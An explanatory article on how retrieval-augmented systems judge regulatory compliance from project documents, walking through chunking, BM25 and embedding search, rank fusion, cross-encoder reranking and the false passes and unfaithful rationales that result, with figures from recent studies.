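# Automated compliance judgments from project documents: how retrieval, reranking and language-model verdicts go wrong

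## What does an automated compliance judgment consist of?

In an automated compliance judgment, a computer system uses a project's own documents to decide whether the project meets a written requirement. Auditors and regulators traditionally do this by hand. They take a condition from a law or standard, look through plans and reports for evidence, and record a finding with the reasons for it. Newer systems automate most of this work. A search program finds text relevant to the condition. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it receives, then produces a yes-or-no answer and a written justification. Engineers call this combination retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

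The *project documents* are the plans, policies, reports and annexes that describe the project. For software and AI, they include README files, which introduce a code repository, and model cards, the fact sheets that developers publish alongside an AI model. A *requirement* is one written condition that the project must meet. It often has several elements, and the project must satisfy all of them. *CTRAG* (Roman, Rafferty and Devereux, 2026) gives a typical example from a corporate security audit, in which the question is whether a company's procedures assign roles for responding to security incidents. The analyst has to confirm that the documents name the roles and set out the responsibilities, and that someone has reviewed the policy within the past 12 months.

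### An example with four passages

In an invented example, a project is due for assessment on 1 December 2026. The project must have an outside body test its system's error rate at least every 12 months, and it must publish the result. Four places in its documents are relevant to this requirement.

| Passage | Document | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Plan, 2024 | The project promises yearly outside tests. |
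| B | Report, 2026 | The project's own team tested the system in March 2026. |
| C | Policy, 2026 | The project records outside tests in Annex 4. |
| D | Annex 4 | Latest outside test: 11 May 2024. Result unpublished. |

The right answer is "not met", because more than 30 months passed between the latest outside test and the assessment, and the project never published the result. Only D shows this. Passage A contains a promise, B describes a recent test that doesn't count because of who ran it, and C refers to the annex. A human auditor would follow that reference and find D. The usual pipeline doesn't follow references. It ranks pieces of text by how well they match the requirement, so it selects D only if D ranks high enough.

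### From documents to verdict

*ReCon* (Negi, Jain and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published match to the full sequence of steps. It checks organisations' security policies against ISO 27002:2022, an international standard with 93 security controls.

Their software first cuts each document into *passages*, also called chunks, which it indexes and retrieves as single units. It adds paragraphs to a passage until the next one would exceed a length limit, then starts a new passage that repeats a little of the previous one's end, so that text at the boundary keeps some context. Passage lengths vary between systems. Roman and colleagues tried 200 to 3,000 characters and settled on 800, the length of a longish paragraph.

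Next comes *first-stage retrieval*, the fast search that picks candidate passages from the whole collection. It works by matching words or by comparing embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A slower model then reorders the candidates. This *cross-encoder* takes the requirement and one passage together and gives the pair a relevance score, and in this role it goes by the name of reranker. The system keeps the k highest-ranked passages, the *top-k*, and discards the rest. Roman and colleagues set k at 4 because more passages brought in irrelevant text and fewer sometimes left out a necessary detail. (Negi and colleagues write K for the wider set of candidates and N for the final selection.)

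The program now assembles a prompt from the requirement, the top-k passages and some instructions, and sends it to the language model. These passages are the only information about the project that the model receives. The model returns a *verdict*, the system's answer on whether the documents show that the requirement is met, and a *rationale*, the written justification, which usually cites passages. Builders often require a fixed format so that other software can process the reply. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) describes an agent in which the model must return a score between 0 and 1 and an explanation as a structured record. The agent stores no score if it cannot parse the reply.

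If all four passages of the example reach the model, it has what it needs. Suppose instead that k is 3 and that D, a terse annex entry with few words in common with the requirement, comes fourth. The model receives A, B and C, and might well produce this:

> Met. The project has committed to yearly outside tests (A). The most recent test was in March 2026 (B), and the project keeps a record of outside tests (C).

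Each statement is true and each citation points to the right place, but the verdict is wrong. It is a *false pass*, a verdict of "met" where experts say "not met". A *false fail* is the reverse. One would occur if Annex 4 listed a published outside test from June 2026, but the search missed it and the system judged the requirement "not met" because it found no evidence.

The model's error here comes from confusing two properties of evidence, relevance and sufficiency. A passage is *relevant* if it is about the subject of the requirement, and *sufficient* if it contains enough information to settle whether the requirement is met. All four passages are relevant, but only D is sufficient. Experts who prepare test cases for such systems would mark D as the *gold passage*, the evidence that settles the case. Saha and Shukla (2026) build their whole method around this distinction in *AI-Assisted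 Cybersecurity Policy Assessment*. Their standard example is a policy that demands periodic access reviews without stating who conducts them or how often. A search for "access review" finds this policy, and a careless assessor marks the requirement as met.

Good citations are therefore weak evidence that the verdict is right. In *Policy-as-Skill* (2026), which tests several designs for policy decisions, a language model with retrieval scored 0.994 out of 1 for citation precision, the share of its citations that were correct. It reached exactly the right decision in only about half the cases (0.498), though this was better than the 0.295 scored by the same kind of model without retrieval.

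### Faults in the rationale

Each statement in the rationale for the false pass above was correct. Rationales can also be faulty, as easily when the verdict is right as when it is wrong.

A claim is *supported* if it follows from a passage that the model was given. Suppose the model writes, "Met. The project published the result of its latest outside test in June 2026." No passage mentions a publication in June 2026 or an outside test in that year, so the claim is unsupported, even if the model adds a citation. A reviewer who checks the sentence against all four passages will find the error.

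Now suppose the rationale reads, "Not met. The latest outside test took place on 11 May 2024 (C)." The verdict and date are correct, but the date appears in passage D, while C only names the annex. The claim is *misattributed*, meaning that the cited passage does not support it, though another passage may. This is a nuisance in a file of four passages, but in a file of several hundred, a reviewer might open the policy, find no date, conclude that the model made it up, and overturn a correct verdict.

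The remaining fault does not show in the text. In the rationale "Not met. The latest outside test dates from 11 May 2024 and the result is unpublished (D)", the claim is supported, and the citation and verdict are correct. But if the model reached "not met" because of B, treating a test by the project's own team as proof that no outside test existed, and would have given the same answer with D deleted, then the rationale is not *faithful*, because it does not reflect what produced the verdict. This matters when the facts change. If the project commissions a proper outside test next year, publishes the result and enters it in Annex 4, a system that relies on B will still answer "not met".

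Some designs guarantee a gap of this kind. Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault's agent scores every text using the same fixed summary of its legal corpus. If a text scores badly, the agent later retrieves three legal excerpts to fill the "sources" line of a compliance label. Because the score already exists by then, those excerpts cannot have contributed to it unless they happen to coincide with the passages behind the summary. Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault disclose this, but a person who sees only the label cannot tell.

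Many evaluation tools use "faithful" to mean only "supported by the documents", so a high faithfulness score is no evidence of how a model reached its verdict. In *Policy-as-Skill*, a plain keyword search scores very high on "evidence faithfulness" because it copies its text straight from the documents, but it makes the right decision in only 28.5% of cases.

### Who builds these systems

The design suits security auditing best, since the standards are long lists of separate controls and the evidence is mostly text. Saha and Shukla tested their method on 1,007 controls from the US catalogue NIST SP 800-53, using the real policies of two organisations. Negi and colleagues use only models that run on an ordinary computer, because their method is meant for smaller organisations, which lack trained auditors and may not want to send confidential policies to an outside AI provider. One of the Big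 Four accounting and consulting firms put the system built by Roman and colleagues into use. They tested it on 45 PDF documents and 240 controls, each marked "Pass" or "Fail" by expert analysts. They report that it cut manual review effort by about 60%. It also caught 85% of the cases that should fail, so roughly one failing case in seven received a false pass.

The published examples for grants and permits are less direct. The OptiGov project in Lisbon built a system called ARCCS that compares a proposal, or a company's terms of use, with requirements extracted from a regulation. Its trials used public procurement records and the terms of WhatsApp, Netflix and ChatGPT, not grant applications, though the task has the same structure. *Automated Call for Action* (2026) describes a screening system for industrial emissions that retrieves the permit conditions for a plant, combines them with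 air-quality, weather and complaint data, and recommends whether to investigate.

The AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, is opening up a third field. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, will have to assess their compliance before they put a product on the EU market. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *AIReg-Bench*, cite estimates that such an assessment takes up to two and a half days and costs up to €7,500 per system. They also explain that document-reading tools suit the job because assessors name technical documentation as the most important factor in their decisions.

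The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties this year, though many papers still give the old date of 2 August 2026. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to a lack of technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management. Today's tools therefore judge high-risk documentation before the duties apply and before most of the standards have been published.

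Early tools for the AI Act were simpler than the pipeline above. *Model Card Regulatory Check*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, describes an app that scans a model card for headings that a 2022 draft of the Act seemed to call for. *Compliance Cards* (2024) proposed a set of if-then rules over structured data that developers fill in themselves. Makovec, Rei and Novalija introduced a language model in *Preparing AI for Compliance* (2024). They gave GPT-4 model cards, dataset cards and README files and asked what the law implied for them. The output was reasoning for a future training dataset, not a verdict.

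Makovec and colleagues also search in the opposite direction: their program uses the README file as the query and retrieves articles of the law, as the emissions screener retrieves permit conditions. Errors in this kind of search make the model apply the wrong rule, while errors in searching project documents make it apply the right rule to incomplete evidence, as in the example. The second mistake is harder to notice because the requirement shown is correct.

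### What documents show and what projects do

Even a flawless pipeline judges only a project's documents, and searching them can't establish whether the project behaves as they describe. Negi and colleagues therefore define conformity only as coverage in the documents, excluding whether a control has been put into operation or works. Saha and Shukla point out that an organisation may describe a practice well without following it, or follow a practice without ever writing it down.

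In the example, an outside laboratory might have tested the system in June 2026 and published the result on its own website, but nobody at the project updated Annex 4. The verdict "not met" would then be wrong about the project, even though it correctly reflects the documents. Or someone could record in the annex a test that never took place, and the pipeline would accept it.

The gap is widest where the documents are developers' descriptions of their own work. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched more than four million repository cards on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, along with discussions and records of changes, and found that explicit references to the AI Act were rare. Developers who did write about compliance mostly stated who was responsible for it, often the downstream user, and not how they had achieved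 it. A system that reads such a card will find passages that are relevant to almost any requirement of the Act but sufficient for very few, a difference the heading-checking app would not detect.

Documents also go out of date. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, give the example of a model card that reports a 3% hallucination rate, meaning the share of answers in which a model makes things up. If the rate in actual use climbs to 9%, the card will still say 3%, and a pipeline that cites it will accurately report an outdated figure. For such questions, they propose testing the system itself instead of relying on documents, both before each release and while it is in service.

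## How are candidate passages found, and why is the decisive one missed?

In the four-passage example, the annex entry D settled the case but came fourth in a ranking that kept three. A real project file contains hundreds or thousands of passages, which first-stage retrieval has to reduce to a few dozen candidates. Later stages cannot recover a passage dropped here. System builders therefore judge this stage mainly by *recall*, the share of the relevant passages that the search finds, and less by *precision*, the share of the found passages that are relevant. *RIRAG* (2024), which set a baseline for searching financial regulations, measures recall because the search should cover as much relevant material as possible and leave the next stage to filter out the noise.

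### Cutting documents into passages

The simplest method cuts a document into passages of a fixed number of characters or tokens (the word fragments that language models process). It ignores sentence and clause boundaries, so a cut can split a sentence or clause in two. The usual fix is to make neighbouring passages overlap. With passages of 800 characters and an overlap of 100, the first passage covers characters 1 to 800, the second 701 to 1,500 and the third 1,401 to 2,200. Any sentence of up to 100 characters then appears whole in at least one passage, but a longer one may still be split. *Chunking Strategies for Multimodal AI Systems* (2025) gives 10–25% of the passage length as a typical overlap.

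In *Benchmarking Google Embeddings 2 against Open-Source Models for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2026), overlapping chunks doubled the size of the index, and a search could return two near-copies of the same text. If the language model receives only four passages, a near-copy takes up a quarter of its evidence. *Chunk Twice, Embed Once* (2025) found that overlap had a neutral to negative effect on chemistry texts in most settings.

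Other methods split the text at paragraph ends, or where the topic seems to change. *A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity* (2026) compared 36 methods in six fields. Grouping whole paragraphs did best overall, but it still put a relevant passage among the first five results in only about 59% of searches. The ranking of methods may not hold elsewhere. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and concludes that the gains from more sophisticated splitting are unstable, and that longer passages help with some embedding models and hurt with others.

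### Two searches and one ranking

The standard way to match words is BM25, a formula from the 1990s that still serves as the default in many search engines. It adds up a score for every word t in the requirement:

> BM25 = Σ IDF(t) × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / Lₐᵥ))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length and Lₐᵥ is the average passage length. IDF(t), the inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. If n of N passages contain the word, IDF(t) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)). Among 1,000 passages, a word that occurs in ten gets a weight of about 4.6, and a word that occurs in half gets about 0.7.

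The setting k₁, which is unrelated to the k in top-k, limits the reward for repeating a word. At a common value of 1.2, one occurrence in a passage of average length counts 1, five count about 1.8, and the total never exceeds 2.2. The setting b, often 0.75, penalises long passages because a word is more likely to appear in them by chance. Passage D shares only "outside", "test" and "result" with the requirement, but it is so short that each match counts for more than it would in a long report. "Unpublished", the most informative word in the entry, doesn't match "publish".

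Embedding search needs a measure of how similar two embeddings are. A model computes those of the passages once, in advance, and that of the requirement when the search begins. If q is the list of numbers for the requirement and p the list for a passage, their cosine similarity is

> cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and the bottom is the product of their lengths as vectors. A result near 1 means the lists point in almost the same direction, which usually indicates similar content. This search can match "external evaluation" with "outside test", although the phrases share no words.

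Many systems run both searches and merge the results. They can't simply add the scores, because BM25 has no upper limit and a cosine never exceeds 1. *Reciprocal rank fusion* uses only the positions in the two rankings:

> score = Σ 1 / (60 + rank)

Suppose D ranks 40th in the embedding search and 3rd in the word search. Its score is 1/100 + 1/63 = 0.0259. Its high rank in the word search puts it ahead of a passage that ranks 30th in both searches, which scores 1/90 + 1/90 = 0.0222, but it falls just behind one that ranks 17th in both, which scores 0.0260. If each search returns only its best 30 results, D drops out of the embedding list, keeps only the 0.0159 from the word search, and falls behind the passage that ranks 30th in both.

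Hybrid search of this kind was common in a 2025 competition on regulatory questions, which Gokhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) summarise in *The First Workshop on Regulatory NLP*. Ten of the 16 teams that described their systems used BM25, mostly together with embeddings. On 446 unseen questions, the best entry had a recall of 0.787 in its first ten results. It therefore missed about a fifth of the passages that the organisers had marked as relevant, even though the regulations were well structured.

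### Different words for the same thing

Keyword search fails when the requirement and the document use different terms. *A Hybrid Approach to Information Retrieval and Answer Generation for Regulatory Texts* (2025) identifies this as BM25's main weakness in regulatory work, where one concept often has several names. For example, if a requirement uses the term "outside test" and an annex lists a "third-party evaluation", the annex entry scores zero on both words.

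Matching words is not a very reliable way to find evidence either. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) presents MADQA, a test with 2,250 human-written questions about 800 PDF documents totaling 18,619 pages. Searching for a question's individual words typically matched some 4,000 pages, of which 0.03% contained the evidence. Searching for three-word sequences cut the matches to about one page, but recall was only 51%.

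Embeddings handle synonyms, but one list of numbers has to represent the whole passage, so details such as a date or the tester's name may barely change the numbers. Passage B, about the test by the project's own team, is likely to end up close to a requirement about outside tests, because nearly everything in it except the tester fits. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) proves a further limit. For lists of a given length, some collections contain combinations of documents that no query can retrieve together as the top results. The proof covers models that produce one list per text, and it doesn't identify which combinations will fail. The limit could matter for a requirement with several elements, since the evidence may consist of passages with little in common.

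### Evidence cut in two, and the length of a passage

Suppose a cut falls inside Annex 4, so that the heading "Outside tests of error rate" ends one passage and the line "11 May 2024, unpublished" starts the next. The heading's passage matches the requirement but contains no evidence. The evidence is in the next passage, which has little that either search can match. Tables and forms, which are common in project files, are especially vulnerable to this. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?*, running text alone was enough to answer only 42% of the questions. The others depended at least partly on layout, tables or visual elements such as ticked boxes.

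Longer passages split a document in fewer places, but they carry more irrelevant text. Roman and colleagues tested this trade-off before settling on 800 characters. They ran five language models on the same controls, with passages of 200, 800, 1,600 and 3,000 characters and a k of 1, 3 or 5. The search used embeddings only. The prompt in these first runs contained no worked examples. They then added examples of how expert analysts decide difficult cases, dropped the 200-character size, fixed k at 4 and reran four of the models. The scores below are GPT-4's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number that is high only if both are high (twice their product, divided by their sum).

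| Passage length in characters | "Compliant", plain prompt, k = 5 | "Compliant", worked examples, k = 4 | "Non-compliant", plain prompt, k = 5 | "Non-compliant", worked examples, k = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 22 | – | 7 | – |
| 800 | 55 | 82 | 24 | 62 |
| 1,600 | 66 | 80 | 35 | 59 |
| 3,000 | 64 | 74 | 44 | 56 |

Longer passages did better with the plain prompt, but with worked examples, shorter passages did better, and the overall scores of the other three models also fell as passages grew.

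The first result is partly due to the amount of text, since five passages of 3,000 characters give the model almost four times as much text as five of 800. When the amount is kept roughly equal, the advantage mostly disappears. Five passages of 800 characters scored 55 for "compliant" and 24 for "non-compliant", three of 1,600 scored 62 and 28, and one of 3,000 scored 44 and 30.

Roman and colleagues give two reasons why long passages did worse in the end. The relevant sentence gets buried in a long prompt, and search works less well on passages that mix several subjects. Only the first can explain the reversal. The worked examples changed the prompt but not the index, so any search problems caused by long passages were already present in the first runs. The reversal must therefore come mainly from how the models used the passages they received. With the plain prompt, for instance, they failed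 vendors that met a control through a compliant cloud provider, which the analysts accept. One plausible explanation is that a model without the analysts' rules benefits from any extra context, while a model that has the rules needs only the evidence and is distracted by the rest.

The numbers behind this are small. The published percentages correspond to 183 scored controls, and GPT-4's results at 800 and 3,000 characters differ by 12 controls. The team ran no significance tests and didn't compare the retrieved passages with the analysts' evidence. It treated "no evidence" answers as a sign that the search had failed, but they are only a rough guide to search failures.

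Experiments in other fields suggest that no single passage length suits every question. *A Systematic Study of Biomedical Retrieval Pipeline Trade-offs in Performance and Efficiency* (2026) found that passage length made almost no difference on average, but questions about single facts did best with passages of 128 tokens, roughly a short paragraph, and research questions with 2,048. Compliance requirements can be of either kind, so an index with one passage length has to serve both. Checking the date of the latest test takes a single fact, while judging whether a procedure assigns suitable responsibilities may require reading a page.

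### Evidence in several places, and references nobody follows

Sometimes no single passage is enough. The policy may define who counts as an outside body, a report may name the tester, and an annex may give the date. Each passage has to rank in the top-k on its own, against passages that repeat the requirement's wording. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?*, the number of pages between two pieces of evidence did not affect success, but accuracy was 38 percentage points lower when the pieces came from dissimilar contexts. A policy clause and a table row are dissimilar in this sense.

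Both searches treat the words "Annex 4" in passage C as ordinary text, even though this cross-reference shows where to look next. *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (Ju and Lee, 2026) describes RefWalk, a system that follows such references. Ju and Lee worked with 12 Korean regulations on research funding, 718 articles in all, in which a law refers to a decree, the decree to a notice and so on. Because the regulations phrase their references in fixed ways, Ju and Lee could find them with simple text patterns, and they recorded each one as a link between two articles. RefWalk starts with an embedding search, then adds every article that is one link away from its best results. In the example, finding C would also bring in D. A cross-encoder then scores the enlarged pool against three versions of the question.

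The test had 231 questions, which a language model expanded from 56 official ones. Embedding search with a cross-encoder had a recall of 57.9% in the first ten results. Adding the links raised this to 60.6%, and the full system reached 63.8%. A stricter measure, more informative for compliance, is the share of questions for which *all* the necessary articles were in the first ten. It rose from 39.0% to 45.9%. RefWalk found the necessary article for 89.6% of the questions that needed just one, but it found the full set for only 10.5% of the hardest group, which combined conditions with references across documents. Splitting the question into parts and searching for each one, an obvious alternative for requirements with several elements, did worse than a single embedding search (33.8% against 38.5%).

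When RefWalk fuses rankings, it keeps only the largest contribution to a passage's score instead of adding them all up, so D would keep its 1/63 however badly it did in the other rankings. This improved recall by about one percentage point over the usual sum, with nearly all of the gain on questions that needed several articles or documents.

Ju and Lee also measured whether the final answers cited the right articles. With a 35-billion-parameter model, citation F1 was 54.9 for RefWalk and 46.7 for an ordinary pipeline. Better retrieval accounts for about five of those eight points. The rest comes from RefWalk's answer format, which makes the model list each claim under the article it is based on. Without that format, RefWalk scored 51.8. With a four-billion-parameter model, retrieval accounts for less than four of the ten points gained.

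The result probably overstates the method's benefit a little, because the rules that define the correct set of articles also follow some of the references in the regulations. Project documents refer to one another less consistently than regulations do, with phrases such as "see the attached report", and sometimes the attachment is missing from the file. On a second set of questions, about US health privacy rules with a simpler structure, a plain word search already had a recall of 94%, so the links could add little.

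### Growing collections

Adding documents to the index makes the decisive one harder to find, even if it stays in the index. Subedi, Abdelaty and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *When More Documents Hurt RAG*, noticed this in the Wyoming transport department's chatbot, which searches 1,128 manuals, specifications and reports. To isolate the effect, they took 32 questions whose answers were in 16 known documents. They kept those 16 in the index, added others at random and ran the same embedding search at each index size.

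With only the 16 documents, the first ten results always included a passage from the question's own document. At 54 documents, recall was .975 and precision was .759, meaning that about three-quarters of the ten passages came from the right document. At 1,128 documents, recall was .750 and precision was .281, so for about a quarter of the questions, none of the first ten passages came from the right document. The decisive passage may well have been missed more often than that, because any passage from the right document counted as a hit, whether or not it contained the answer. Results got worse because more documents meant more passages that resembled the question. Shortcuts in the software can't explain the decline, since the team used an exact search.

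Passages from large document categories tend to displace those from small ones in the search results. Crash reports make up about 2% of the Wyoming documents but 35% of the passages. When asked about safety at crusher sites, where machines break up rock for road building, the system returned text on highway safety plans and missed the inspection procedure in the construction manual. Subedi and colleagues found the same tendency in the collections of six other states, where passages in smaller categories had a larger share of their nearest neighbours in other categories. A dozen-line annex stored among long reports faces a similar risk of being missed.

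One remedy, *hard scoping*, picks one category for each question and searches only that one. It solved the crusher case, because a rule that matched the word "inspection" sent the search to the construction manual. But a wrong choice excludes the evidence completely. On a mixed collection from nine public sources, a small language model picked the right source for only a third of the questions, and hard scoping lowered the share of correct answers from 78.2% to 56.4%. *Soft scoping* searches both the most promising categories and the whole collection, then merges the result lists by reciprocal rank fusion. A wrong guess then does little harm, and the share rose to 82.7%.

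On Wyoming's own documents, however, neither kind made a significant difference to the answers: 31.5% were correct without scoping, 32.5% with hard scoping and 31.0% with soft. Cleaner search results did not by themselves produce better answers, at least with the small models that the team used. (Adding a cross-encoder didn't help on these documents either.)

For compliance systems, the danger depends on what the index contains. A file of about 50 documents is at the harmless end of the range tested in the Wyoming experiment. An index of many projects' files is not, but the system can safely exclude every project except the one it is judging. Restricting the search by document type is riskier, because a rule that sends every question about testing to the "reports" folder would always miss D, which is in an annex.

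### Reading everything, or searching again

Some current models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens at once, so a search may be unnecessary. The 800 PDFs in MADQA average about 15,000 tokens each, so a 512,000-token prompt would hold over 30 such documents, enough for many project files. When the prompt contains the complete file, the annex cannot be split between passages or left out by the ranking.

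Language models are now good at finding a stated fact in a long text. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on inputs of 512,000 tokens. All four came close to the maximum on *recall* tasks, in which the answer is stated somewhere in the text. They did much worse on *state tracking*, in which the model has to work out a current situation from a long series of changes. On three of the six state-tracking tasks, they were often no better than a naive strategy such as guessing. The models were instructed not to write code, which would have made some of these tasks easy. In a compliance file, finding the entry "11 May 2024" is recall, but establishing which version of a policy applies after five amendments is closer to state tracking.

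Similar text appears to reduce accuracy more than length does. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) varied the input from 512 to 32,000 tokens and surrounded the evidence with either neutral filler or competing statements in the same format. Neutral filler did not reduce accuracy even at 32,000 tokens, but accuracy fell as the amount of competing material grew. Project files are full of competing material, such as last year's report, the draft of the policy and the test of another component.

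Weaker models also lose accuracy on longer inputs when answering ordinary questions about documents. Across 26 models in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Most of the models also made up answers about things the documents didn't contain more often as the text got longer. This is a particular worry for organisations that keep their documents in-house and rely on models they can run themselves.

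The other alternative is to let the model search repeatedly. You, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* that a judge given a fixed packet of material can't obtain what is missing from it, whereas an agent can request another document before it decides. For example, an agent that reads passage C can open Annex 4. But when they compared such judges on existing benchmarks, the gains were uneven.

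Tests on document collections mostly favour repeated search over a single search. On MADQA, Gemini 3 Pro answered 82.2% of questions correctly when it could search repeatedly with BM25, against 78.6% with Google's single-search service. For GPT-5 the figures were 77.7% and 49.6%, but the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with the single search. People using the same search tool also answered 82.2% correctly, and people given the right pages answered 99.4%. The gap of about 17 points shows how much accuracy is still lost in searching, for people and models alike. Giving a model access to the whole collection did not close the gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote its own code to work through all the documents, processed 270 million tokens at a cost of $850, and scored 70.5%, ten points less than with the search tool.

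*Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026) later tested stronger models on a much larger collection. GPT-5.5 searched about 100,000 documents with BM25, which returned up to 1,000 results per search. The model saw short excerpts from the first five and could then page further down the list or open a document. It answered 83.1% of 830 difficult questions correctly. Its searches returned 94.7% of the evidence documents, but the model saw excerpts from only 73.6% and opened or cited 58.9%. Most of the missed evidence was therefore lost after the search, when the model chose what to read. Many questions don't need every evidence document, so this did less damage than the figures might suggest. Missing evidence matters more when checking a requirement with four elements, because each element needs support.

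Later searches also return fewer new results. In 26,482 recorded sessions of an older agent, *ITER* (2026) found that on average 7.6 of the ten results were new in the second search and only 3.9 from the eighth onward, because the agent kept rephrasing nearly the same query. Repeated searching is also slow. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) reports an average of 107 seconds per query for an agent and 0.67 seconds for a standard search. For an audit with 240 controls, searched one after another, an agent would take about seven hours and a standard search under three minutes. An auditor who now spends days on the job might accept the wait, and many of the searches could run in parallel.

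The harder problem for compliance is deciding when to stop searching. The questions in these benchmarks have an answer somewhere in the collection, and an agent can finish once it has found one. But a requirement may have no evidence, or it may have evidence that looks complete and isn't. In the example, an agent that reads the promise in A and the recent test in B has what looks like an answer. It will find the test from May 2024 if it goes on to C and opens the annex, but if it stops at B, it will return the same false pass as the simple pipeline.

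## How does a cross-encoder reorder passages, and what does it get wrong?

In the four-passage example, D can survive the first-stage search and still disappear when the cross-encoder reorders the candidates.

### One input, one score

Nogueira and Cho (2019), in *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*, adapted an early Google language model to this job, and many later rerankers follow their design. The software joins the two texts into one sequence: an opening marker, the requirement, a separator, the passage and another separator. The model turns every token of the sequence into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates each token's list with a weighted mixture of the lists of all tokens in both texts. After the last layer, the list at the opening marker serves as a summary of the pair. Multiplying it by learned weights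 and adding up the products gives one raw score, z. The last step, which *CoRT* (2020) sets out formally, squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid function:

> s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An embedding model also uses attention, but only within one text at a time. It compresses passage B into a single list of numbers before the requirement arrives, so it can't compare "outside body" in the requirement with "own team" in the passage. A cross-encoder can, because both phrases are in the same input. Its training determines how much weight it gives the comparison.

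Suppose that a cross-encoder gives the four passages these invented scores:

| Passage | Content | Raw score z | After the sigmoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Promise of yearly outside tests | 4.1 | .98 |
| C | Project records outside tests in Annex 4 | 3.2 | .96 |
| B | Own team's test, March 2026 | 2.9 | .95 |
| D | Latest outside test 11 May 2024, unpublished | 0.4 | .60 |

With k = 3, the system drops D, the only decisive passage, so the language model is likely to return the same false pass as before. Yet the order is reasonable by the standard the cross-encoder learned in training.

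### What the training data call relevant

In training, the model receives pairs that carry a label, y = 1 for relevant and y = 0 for not relevant. The training program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss:

> loss = −[y × ln(s) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − s)]

A score of .98 gives a loss of 0.02 if the pair is labeled relevant and 4.1 if it is labeled not relevant. Engineers call this a *pointwise* loss because it is calculated for each pair separately.

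The labels usually come from MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection built from questions people typed into Bing. *Understanding the Behaviors of BERT in Ranking* (2019) describes the task as ranking passages by whether they contain the answer. The passages average 56 words, according to *The Role of Complex NLP in Transformers for Text Ranking?* (2022). Annotators labelled about one passage per question as relevant, choosing from Bing's first ten results.

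A passage that answers a web question usually repeats the question's subject and then states the answer. Passage A has this form. A web searcher who wanted to know whether the project has yearly outside tests would probably accept "The project promises yearly outside tests" as an answer. An auditor wouldn't, but MS MARCO contains no auditors' labels, so training on it doesn't teach a model that a promise is weaker evidence than a dated entry in an annex.

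*Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (Lu, Chen and Eickhoff, 2025) examines a small cross-encoder and finds that it computes something close to the BM25 formula. Some of its attention components count how often the query's words, or words with similar meanings, occur in the passage, adjusting for repetition and passage length as BM25 does. Another part of the model stores how rare each word is. A reranker of this kind can match synonyms, but it mostly measures how much of the requirement's subject the passage covers.

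### Why only a shortlist gets a score

A cross-encoder reads the requirement and a passage together, so it has to process every passage again for each new requirement. *Chunking, Retrieval, and Re-ranking* (Maharjan and Yadav, 2026) gives rough figures of 15 milliseconds to search a million documents by embeddings and 50 to 150 milliseconds to score 20 with a cross-encoder. At that rate, scoring a million passages would take about 42 minutes to two hours per requirement.

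A single project file is much smaller. At the same speeds, scoring 1,000 passages would take 2.5 to 7.5 seconds per requirement, or 10 to 30 minutes for an audit with 240 controls. An organisation could therefore skip the shortlist and score every passage, which would seem to solve the problem of losing evidence in the first search.

Giving a reranker more documents to score may make the results worse. *Drowning in Documents* (Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues, 2024, revised July 2025) tested rerankers on increasing numbers of documents, up to the whole collection. The benefit shrank as the number grew, and beyond a certain point quality fell. The rerankers often gave high scores to documents that shared no words or meaning with the query.

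Rare scoring errors add up as the number of candidates grows. Suppose one irrelevant passage in 200 scores higher than the decisive one. Among 40 candidates, there will be 0.2 such passages on average, and the decisive one will nearly always stay in the top four. Among 1,000 candidates, there will be five on average, enough to push it out in most cases. Besides saving time, the shortlist removes many passages that the cross-encoder would have scored too high.

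The best shortlist length varies. In *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026), answers improved up to about 30 documents on one test and 40 on another, then levelled off or got worse. That reranker receives the whole list in one input, so input length may be the cause. A cross-encoder that scores each query-passage pair separately avoids this problem but still has the one that Jacob and colleagues found.

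### On the subject, but no proof

*Language Model Re-rankers are Steered by Lexical Similarities* (Hagström, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compared six rerankers with plain BM25 on three sets of questions, measuring how often each ranked a gold passage first. On questions about Wikipedia articles, BM25 did so 46% of the time and the rerankers 56% to 85%. On fact-checking, where the query is a claim and the passages are possible evidence from the web, the figures were 66% for BM25 and only 65% to 73% for the rerankers. All six rerankers agreed more closely with BM25's scores than with the human labels.

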